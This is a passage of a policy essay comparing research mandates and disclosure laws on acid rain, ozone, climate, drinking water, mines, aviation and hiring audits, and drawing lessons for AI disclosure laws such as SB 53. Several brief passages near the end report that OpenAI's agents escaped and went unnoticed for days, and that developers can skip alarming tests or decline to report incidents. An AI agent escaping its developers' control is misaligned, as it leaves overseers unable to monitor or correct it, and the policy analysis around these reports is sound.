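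If Congress had passed the same law in 1984, every stage of the cuts would have come six years earlier. At the 2010 rate, six more years of full cuts would have been worth about $730 billion and saved roughly 100,000 lives. These estimates are probably too high, since the country had fewer people in the 1990s and an earlier law might have been weaker. But even half the dollar figure is about $365 billion, compared with perhaps $18 billion saved by not controlling the pollution during those years.

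The research programme was responsible for only part of this loss. *Acid Rain Controls* says that the ten-year study held up legislation, but Reagan opposed controls and might have vetoed a bill even without the study. The programme gave opponents a respectable reason to wait, and they had no deadline for deciding.

Most of the harm was to human health, which was also outside the main dispute. Legislators had asked for research on the points they were arguing about, and the questions that Riordan lists as receiving most of the new money from 1983 concern lakes, forests, emissions and where the acid falls, but not health. Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment did consider health, estimating in *Acid Rain and Transported Air Pollutants* (1984) that sulphates and other fine particles might cause about 2 percent of deaths in the United States and Canada, although its range included zero.

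The supporters of research had assumed that widespread environmental damage was unlikely within five to ten years. They may have been right about sudden damage, but the effects of acid also build up slowly in soil and water. NAPAP (2011) told Congress that the power-station cuts under the 1990 law were not enough to let the most sensitive regions recover fully, or even to prevent further acidification there.

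### Europe set a limit first

European governments acted before the science was settled. Norway and Sweden, which received much of their acid rain from abroad, had pressed for action since the early 1970s. Norway's eight-year research programme cost $16 million, a small fraction of what the United States spent. Thirty-four countries, including the United States and Canada, signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, but it set no limits on emissions.

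Germany at first resisted binding cuts, then began to support them in the early 1980s when the public became alarmed about dying forests. Scientists now think acid rain was only one of many causes of the forest decline, so later evidence weakened one of Germany's reasons for acting. Germany also had a sounder reason to want an international agreement, since more than half of its acid rain came from other countries.

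In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, 17 European countries and Canada agreed to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. The United States, the United Kingdom, Poland and Spain refused to sign. The 30 percent figure was a political compromise that took no account of which countries did the most damage or could cut most cheaply. By 1993, the countries in the protocol had together cut their emissions by more than half, while American emissions fell by only about a tenth between 1980 and 1990. The protocol did not cause all of its members' cuts, because some governments had promised cuts they already planned to make, and heavy industry collapsed in eastern Europe after 1989.

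Research continued under the European limit and helped governments design a better one. Scientists mapped *critical loads*, the largest amounts of acid that different ecosystems were thought able to receive without lasting harm. These loads were a more detailed version of the Canadian target that American scientists had rejected as too simple. A second protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, set a different ceiling for each country based on these maps and a computer model of costs. It allowed Greece to emit more than it had in 1980. The United Kingdom, which had refused a 30 percent cut nine years earlier, accepted an 80 percent cut by 2010.

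## Ozone and climate: research with and without a duty to decide

Europe's sulphur treaties set a limit first, and governments then used research to improve it. The 1987 ozone treaty took the same approach and also set dates by which governments had to review the evidence again. Three years later, the United States passed a climate research law that required equally regular assessments but did not require anyone to act on them.

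### A hypothesis that industry disputed

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, threatened the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reaction releases it again.

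Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons pointed out that nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making the compounds if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. This was an early if-then commitment, although DuPont would decide for itself which evidence was reputable. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1976 that some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements.

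In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require several agencies to study the ozone layer and report regularly. It also told the EPA to propose controls on anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the layer and so endanger health or welfare. The EPA did not have to wait for proof of harm. In 1978 federal agencies banned most CFC spray cans, using older laws on toxic substances, food and drugs.

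After that the danger seemed to shrink. The academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss rose from about 7 percent in 1976 to 16 percent in 1979, then fell to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. In 1980 the EPA had suggested capping other uses of CFCs, but it dropped the idea under President Reagan. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued in 1984, arguing that the EPA's notice had triggered its duty under the 1977 law. The settlement set deadlines for the EPA to decide whether to regulate, so officials could no longer wait indefinitely for the science to become clearer.

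### A first cut before the cause was known

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits. Two months later, scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly 40 percent in about ten years, which none of the models behind the reassuring estimates had predicted.

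Researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from CFCs, a change in air circulation or the solar cycle had caused the ozone hole. The question was still open when countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. American research aircraft were flying into the hole that month, and their results came out about two weeks after the signing. Ozone was lowest where the aircraft found the most chlorine monoxide, the compound that chlorine forms as it destroys ozone.

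The protocol's original text, in the British foreign ministry's treaty collection (FCDO 1990), froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and by 50 percent from 1998. The last cut would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the voting countries, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so opponents who wanted to use scientific doubt to stop it would have had to win that vote.

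Two other clauses connected research to decisions. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after, the parties had to reassess the limits using reports from expert panels that they had convened at least a year earlier. They could then speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. The faster schedule would bind every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

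The parties used these powers twice in five years. The table shows the schedule for richer countries, with the later dates taken from the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years.

| Meeting | What scientists had found | Limits on the original CFCs | Other chemicals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
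| Montreal, 1987 | Models predicted losses if emissions grew; cause of the Antarctic hole unsettled | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | Man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole; ozone had also fallen over northern middle latitudes | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 | Phase-out of halons and two solvents |
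| Copenhagen, 1992 | Losses outside the tropics extended into spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 | Faster phase-outs; first limits on methyl bromide and on HCFCs, which were replacing CFCs |

The new evidence changed minds in industry too. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the science did not call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. In the middle of the month an international panel organised by NASA reported the northern ozone losses. About three weeks after the chairman's letter, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, having taken 13 years to decide that the evidence was reputable.

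The 1987 cuts would not have been enough, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and chlorine would have kept building up even with CFC use at half the 1986 rate. The first agreement mattered mostly because it committed countries to a schedule they could tighten quickly.

Recovery is slow for the same reason. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), reports that ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The level of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the hole appeared. One year of low ozone loss is little evidence of recovery, and WMO (2025) attributes the low loss in 2024 partly to natural variation. The next full assessment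 is due on 31 December 2026, according to a timetable from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

### Two laws, signed a day apart

The 1990 law that capped the pollution behind acid rain also required the United States to phase out CFCs, and obliged the EPA to adopt a faster schedule whenever the Montreal Protocol did. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 15 November 1990. The next day he signed the Global Change Research Act, which set up a federal research programme on climate and other global changes. The act requires the government to send the president and Congress an assessment at least every four years, covering findings, remaining uncertainties, effects on the country and trends for the next 25 to 100 years.

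The act doesn't require the president, Congress or any agency to do anything once an assessment arrives. If nobody acts, emissions stay legal.

The government has completed five assessments, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2018 and 2023. Even the duty to write them proved hard to enforce. The second was due in 2004, and the administration of George W. Bush produced a substitute in 2008 only after environmental groups won a court order. The groups could sue over a missing report, but unlike the ozone campaigners, they had no decision deadline to enforce. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the team writing the sixth assessment.

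The assessments recorded a large change in what scientists agreed on. In 1990 the UN's climate panel thought it would take a decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. By 2009 the second American assessment called global warming "unequivocal and primarily human-induced", and a 2017 volume of the fourth assessment found no convincing alternative explanation. The fifth assessment, quoted in ABC News' *What to know as EPA announces repeal of power plant emissions limits* (2026), said that climate change was already making it harder to maintain "safe homes and healthy families".

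Scientists narrowed the range for future warming much more slowly. In 1979 an academy panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The UN panel's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4 degrees, half as wide after 42 years. A government waiting for an exact figure would still not have had one, but the low end of the 1979 range, which most favoured delay, had become much less plausible.

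Congress never passed a general limit on greenhouse gases. The Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. A bill to cap emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. By then few climate scientists doubted that humans were causing the warming, so scientific disagreement cannot explain the result.

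### The duty that a court found

Federal limits came from a different law, the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to regulate any pollutant from new vehicles that it judges a danger to health or welfare. In 2003 the agency declined to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the act, and that uncertainty could excuse the EPA only if it was too profound for the agency to make a reasoned judgement.

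Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains that the *endangerment finding* of December 2009 was the direct result. The EPA based it largely on assessments by the American programme, the UN panel and the National Academy's research council. The science that Congress had paid for since 1990 thus led to federal limits on vehicles, starting with the 2012 models, once another law required an official to answer a question about it.

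The ruling alone was not enough. EPA staff emailed the White House a draft finding in December 2007, but officials there declined to open the email. The agency issued the finding only after Barack Obama became president. A duty to decide made it harder to do nothing, but an unwilling administration could still delay until it left office.

A later administration could also reverse the decision. On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles that depended on it (EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). In 2025 the agency had also considered challenging the science. Its proposal drew more than 570,000 comments (JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA’s Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*). The Energy Department had also commissioned a report from five scientists who, according to Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown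 Insufficient to Pause Endangerment Case, Groups Argue* (2025), contradicted established research. In the end the EPA relied on a new reading of the Clean Air Act (Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*), so the repeal did not depend on attacking the science, which decades of converging evidence had made hard to do.

Twenty-four states and about a dozen counties and cities challenged the repeal in March, according to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme. The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

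Power plants, which produce 24 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions, have had even fewer limits. The Supreme Court blocked the first national limits for existing plants, issued in 2015, before they took effect. Rules from 2024 would have made existing coal plants and new gas plants cut their carbon pollution by 90 percent. On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of these rules and proposed to remove every remaining greenhouse gas standard for the power sector (EPA 2026).

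### A reporting duty that set no limit

In a spending law for 2008, Congress did order the EPA to make large emitters report their greenhouse gases, and the agency began collecting data in 2010. Chemnick (2026) writes in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* that about 8,200 emitters must now report each year. The reports may have changed companies' own behaviour, but no level of reported emissions obliged the government to set a limit.

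In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end the reporting duty for 46 of the 47 types of source it covers. If the agency adopted the plan unchanged, no industry would have to report its 2025 emissions, according to EPA (2025). In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for those reports from 31 March to 30 October and left the repeal for a later rule. It argued that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment", as quoted in ESG Post's *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*. A reporting duty is especially vulnerable to this argument when no decision has to follow from the reports, because opponents can treat the lack of a response as proof that the information is useless.

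Many oil and gas companies asked the EPA to keep the programme, but their support for disclosure depended partly on how much they would have to disclose. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) shows that the industry was also lobbying to weaken a new method for calculating methane emissions. In 2025 a consultant had predicted that the method would multiply some companies' reported methane by four to ten.

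### Was ozone simply the easier problem?

A rival explanation is that CFCs were cheap to give up. Only five American companies made them, and CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, whereas fossil fuels run most of the economy. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By the EPA's figures, the country would have gained over $1 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs. No country can expect a similar gain from cutting carbon dioxide on its own, because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

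The best evidence for this explanation comes from hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they trap heat. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce them. Congress had never limited carbon dioxide, but in 2020 it passed a law to cut American production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent. The economics were the same as for ozone, since few companies made HFCs, substitutes were available and the manufacturers supported the law.

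But the explanation is partly wrong about the order of events. Good substitutes for the main uses of CFCs were not on sale in 1987. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and restarted it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The limit gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. The protocol's technical panels, which included engineers from the affected industries, then helped find alternatives sooner than expected. Electronics firms, for instance, replaced CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or redesigned production so that circuit boards needed no cleaning.

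The number of companies cannot explain the timing either, since the industry was just as concentrated in 1980, when the EPA's proposal failed. Acid rain also came largely from a limited number of big plants and had known remedies, yet Congress still spent ten years on research. By 1987 the American government had a deadline for its own decision on CFCs, and the Antarctic ozone hole had made delay look dangerous. American manufacturers also preferred a treaty to domestic limits that would not apply to their foreign rivals.

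Economics probably explains most of the difference in outcome. A duty to decide would not have persuaded Congress to phase out coal on the schedule it accepted for CFCs. Governments may also have agreed to such a strong procedure for ozone because they already expected the cuts to be affordable, in which case economics also explains some of the procedure's apparent success.

The difference in speed is harder to explain this way. Countries tightened the CFC limits within three years of the first agreement, and again less than two and a half years later, each time after an assessment the treaty required. The climate assessments led to no federal limit for almost two decades. The first limit came soon after a court told an agency to answer a question it had declined to answer.

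## What disclosure laws did in other fields, and what this suggests for AI

A reporting duty can reduce harm even if no government acts on the reports, because companies may behave differently once others can see what they do. Economists have tested this on factories, restaurants, water suppliers, mines, power plants and hospitals. Violations fell by about a third in the largest study of drinking water, but publishing death rates for heart surgery seems to have left patients worse off.

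### Toxic releases

In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law sets no limit on the releases. By the EPA's count, reported releases fell by about 43 percent in the first eleven years.

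Investors clearly noticed the first figures, released in 1989. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value the day they came out. Journalists were also more likely to write about the companies with the highest figures. Residents may have paid attention too. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that households changed their beliefs about local pollution when they got new data from the inventory, although earlier studies had found no effect on their behavior.

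It is much harder to show that publication made factories cleaner. There was no record of toxic releases before the inventory, so nobody can compare the fall with an earlier trend. Congress also tightened other pollution laws during the same years. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, observed that the existing evidence consisted mainly of share-price studies. Those studies show that investors cared, but not that publication reduced emissions.

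The figures may also be wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that had been reported. They also used Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of numbers in which about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. People who guess or invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit it. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later found that the lead figures had become more accurate, and called this a puzzle.

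Researchers could catch these errors only because someone else was measuring the air. The closest equivalent for AI incidents is a victim who notices the intrusion, as Hugging Face did.

### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results.

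Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, had unusually good data: every inspection from 1996 to 1998, tax records showing the revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Before restaurants received letter grades, their revenue did not depend on their hygiene scores. Afterwards, an A brought a restaurant 5 percent more revenue than a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Inspectors might have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of the state.

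Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to adopt restaurant grades, and people cited that last number in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But they also found that the result doesn't hold up. Using hospital data going back to 1983, they found that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and were already falling when grading began.

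The outbreak was mostly in Southern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state is misleading. Suppose illness fell by 30 percent in Los Angeles and the counties around it, but by 10 percent in the rest of California. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state would suggest that the grades caused a 20-point fall, while comparing it with its neighbours would suggest that they had no effect. Ho and colleagues ran the original test on other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found nearly the same apparent effect.

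In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that illness in Los Angeles had declined relative to the rest of the state, but agreed that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Restaurant chains, for instance, could have spread the improvement, but this cannot explain why illness started to fall several years before the grades were introduced, and the outbreak is a better explanation.

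Grades may still have prevented some illness. In a summary of their working paper, Ho and colleagues note that a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions, so better research designs would miss even a substantial effect. They did not dispute the findings on revenue and inspection scores. But without the hospital data, nobody can tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient, and the Transparency Policy Project cites other research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego. Researchers studying whether an AI law prevents disasters will face the same problem, because disasters are rarer than salmonella outbreaks.

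### Water suppliers and mines

The evidence on drinking water is better. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report that includes any violations of federal health standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the reports to customers, cut violations by 30 to 44 percent and severe violations by 40 to 57 percent.

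Baker, Bennear and Olmstead repeated the exercise nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023). The law treated suppliers differently according to size, which helped them.

| Customers served | What the supplier must do with its report |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 500 | Supply it on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
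| 10,000 or more | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | Mail it and put it online |

Researchers matched suppliers on either side of each of the law's thresholds that had similar features and prior records, then compared how their violations changed. Publication cut violations by about 33 percent, and the effect lasted at least the four years they could observe. Mailing the report or putting it online had little additional effect that held up under different assumptions. Suppliers did not appear to reduce bacteria, which worry customers most, by using so much disinfectant that they broke other standards.

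Surprisingly, customers may have had little to do with it. Most water suppliers are local monopolies, so unhappy households usually cannot switch, and the results did not vary with a community's income or politics. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers learned about their own systems by measuring and reporting, but the researchers had no data on internal procedures to test this.

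Some of the improvement may also exist only in the reported data. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported 76 percent of health violations to the EPA but only about 16 percent of monitoring failures. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts suppliers, found that some took extra samples to avoid violating the rule on coliform bacteria. A supplier broke the rule if it found bacteria in two of 39 monthly samples but not if it found them in two of 40, so one extra clean sample could remove the violation without any change in the water. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to go through paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers.

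Mines are an even cleaner test of the effect of publicity, because the information was already public. American mine operators had to report safety information to a federal agency, which posted it online. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks, made stock-market-listed mine owners repeat the information in their financial reports. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were exempt. Chicago Booth's summary of the results, *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company announced an order about imminent danger in a financial filing as when the order appeared only on the agency's website, apparently because investors were not reading the website.

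### Greenhouse gases and hospital patients

The federal greenhouse gas reporting programme, which the EPA now proposes to end for nearly every industry, also changed behaviour. Yang, Muller and Liang, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants covered by the programme cut their emission rates by 7 percent. But plants that emit less than 25,000 tons a year don't have to report, and emissions at some of these plants rose by at least 25 percent, according to NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). Companies that owned both kinds of plant had moved emissions to the exempt ones. In a later version of the study, Yang and colleagues report that the reduction disappears when they look at whole companies rather than single plants.

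Tomar, in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, looked at industrial facilities more broadly and found that they cut emissions by 7.9 percent after their figures were published. Managers seem to have used the figures to compare their facilities with similar ones, partly because they feared future legislation. He found no clear evidence that measuring emissions and reporting them to the regulator reduced emissions before the figures were published. He is least sure of this result, but it is the most relevant to AI, because California keeps its incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidential, so one developer cannot use them to compare itself with another.

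Hospitals offer the clearest case of harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart-bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with patients elsewhere. Some patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but doctors and hospitals also avoided very sick patients, whose deaths would have damaged their records. The states adjusted the death rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses. On balance, care became more expensive and results got worse, especially for the sickest.

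An AI developer that chooses its own tests, as SB 53 allows, can skip the one most likely to produce an alarming result, which is the equivalent of turning away a very sick patient.

### Two accounts of when disclosure works

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure mostly fails. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that people don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they read, and get far too many to use. Legislators like disclosure anyway because it costs the government almost nothing, offends few people, and lets them avoid harder choices. Ho and colleagues quote Ben-Shahar and Schneider's verdict of "spectacular failure" and note that even they once treated the Los Angeles grades as a model of simplicity.

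In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful. For disclosure to work, they write, people must come across the information when they are about to make a decision, understand it and act on it, and the company must then notice that they acted and find it worthwhile to improve. Most disclosure laws that fail do so at one of these steps. The book's main example was also restaurant grading, and Ho and colleagues point out that it relied entirely on the Los Angeles evidence for this.

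Losing that example weakens their account but does not refute it. The mine study fits it very well, because the same facts had more effect once they reached investors in a document that investors already used. *Digitizing Disclosure*, an experiment with the review site Yelp in San Francisco, fits it too. Posting hygiene scores there reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others, and a prominent warning reduced it by another 9 percent. The water study fits neither account, because Ben-Shahar and Schneider would not have expected a dull annual report to cut violations by a third, and Fung and his co-authors would have expected customers to cause the drop.

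### What carries over to AI

Much of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider say about readers does not apply to frontier developers' safety frameworks. The readers of these frameworks are officials, rival companies and a few hundred specialists, who are paid to read them and have only about a dozen to cover. Ordinary chatbot users are not expected to read them.

Their point about legislators does apply, because California, New York and Illinois all chose disclosure as a measure that people who disagreed could accept, which is the attraction they warn about. Having expert readers also doesn't protect against a report that is wrong or leaves something out. And experts need a way to act on what they read. An investor can sell shares in a dangerous mine, but a scientist who finds a weak safety framework can do little beyond writing about it.

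The studies also differ from the AI laws in what the reports were about.

| Disclosure law | Who decided what counts as bad | Who gathered the facts | Who seems to have reacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurant grades | County | County inspectors | Customers |
| Water reports | EPA | Water suppliers | The suppliers themselves |
| Mine safety in financial reports | Federal regulators | Federal inspectors and mine operators | Investors |
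| Greenhouse gas reports | Nobody | Plants | Rival plants and investors |
| SB 53's safety frameworks | The developer | The developer | Too early to say |

In the water and mining studies, a government had already set binding standards, and people could see from the reports who had broken them, so disclosure made existing limits work better. SB 53 asks developers to report against their own standards, so a cautious company with strict thresholds could look worse than a careless one with loose thresholds. The greenhouse gas programme shows that disclosure can have some effect without a limit, but a ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every plant, while AI developers have no common unit of danger. The state minimum standards that California's agency proposed in November 2026 would also help here, because they would make companies' reports comparable.

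The most promising parallel is with the water suppliers. If they improved because the duty to disclose made them look at their own systems, AI companies might too, even if no outsider reads their reports. OpenAI clearly had something to learn about its own systems, since it did not know for days that its agents had escaped. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to monitor their models during testing, whereas water suppliers have to take samples.

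### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has been more successful than any other industry at getting people to report near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

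The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details from each report before anyone else sees it, and return the part of the form with the pilot's name to the pilot.

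The FAA also gave pilots a personal reason to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, aircraft accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years. NASA eventually received roughly 100,000 reports a year. The reports are very good for discovering problems, but because they are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how common those problems are.

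The American AI laws have almost none of this. They don't cover most near misses. Incident reports come from the company rather than the engineer who saw what happened, and they go to a state government that can also sue the company. California's attorney general questioned OpenAI about its escaped agents and then took the company to court. He may have been right to, but other companies' lawyers will have concluded that volunteering information is risky. A neutral body that took reports from individual engineers and passed on the lessons would avoid some of these problems.

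Anonymous reporting would work less well for AI developers than it does for pilots, though. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess where a report came from. Promising not to penalise a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is also a much larger concession than promising not to suspend one pilot's licence. And the pilots' scheme was meant to supplement other rules, which require airlines to report accidents and an independent federal board to investigate them. Its immunity covers near misses that authorities would otherwise never hear about.

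### The cigarette label

A disclosure law can also take the place of a stronger measure. In January 1964 the US surgeon general reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission then issued a rule requiring both cigarette packs and advertisements to warn that smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer and other diseases.

Congress overrode the FTC before its rule took effect. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required a milder warning, only on packs: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health." It prohibited the FTC, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs or, until July 1969, any warning in advertisements. In 1967 the FTC told Congress that there was virtually no evidence that the label had made a significant difference.

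The label did help tobacco companies. They could tell juries that smokers had known the risk, and they no longer had to worry that each state would require a different warning. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a 1969 revision of the law blocked some claims that companies should have given smokers better warnings.

The one feature that worked against the industry was the expiry date. As July 1969 approached, the FTC revived its plan for warnings in advertisements, and the agency that licenses broadcasters proposed to ban cigarette advertising on the air. Congress had to take up the subject again, and it banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from January 1971. The draft federal AI bill of June 2026, which would have required some disclosure while blocking state laws on AI development, also had an expiry date, after three years. The cigarette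 case suggests that this would be one of the bill's most important provisions.

### New York City's hiring audits

The earliest test of disclosure rules for AI went badly. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prohibits employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

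Employers published only 19 audits in the first six months, according to a count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to candidates.

These numbers don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. A company that says a human makes the final choice can conclude that its software falls outside the definition, and nobody can tell from its website whether it is exempt or ignoring the law. Publishing a bad ratio could also help a rejected candidate sue. Penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), so not publishing may well be cheaper.

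The audits that did appear were hard to interpret. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process. A tool that looks fair by itself could still produce unfair results if managers overrule it selectively.

The frontier laws avoid the worst of these mistakes. They cover companies based on computing power and revenue, so a large developer can't easily claim to be exempt, and everyone knows which dozen or so websites to check. But developers still decide whether an event was an incident, and the same kind of discretion left the hiring law with little effect. OpenAI has already used this discretion in Europe, where it filed no report on the RubyGems case.

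### How much AI companies disclose without a law

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023. The third edition of their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. The average score fell to about 41, from 58 the year before. This edition appeared in December 2025, too early to reflect SB 53 or the EU's enforcement powers, so it mostly shows what companies publish voluntarily.

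The fall is partly due to changes in how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues made the questions harder and kept only 9 of the previous 100 unchanged. They also had fewer company reports to work from. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, often with information they had never published before, but only seven of the 23 companies approached in 2025 agreed to. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers had to search for public information.

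Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training but did not in 2025, although it was among the three highest scorers that year. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Trade secrets and security cannot fully explain xAI's low score if IBM can disclose so much, although IBM competes less directly at the frontier and has less to hide.

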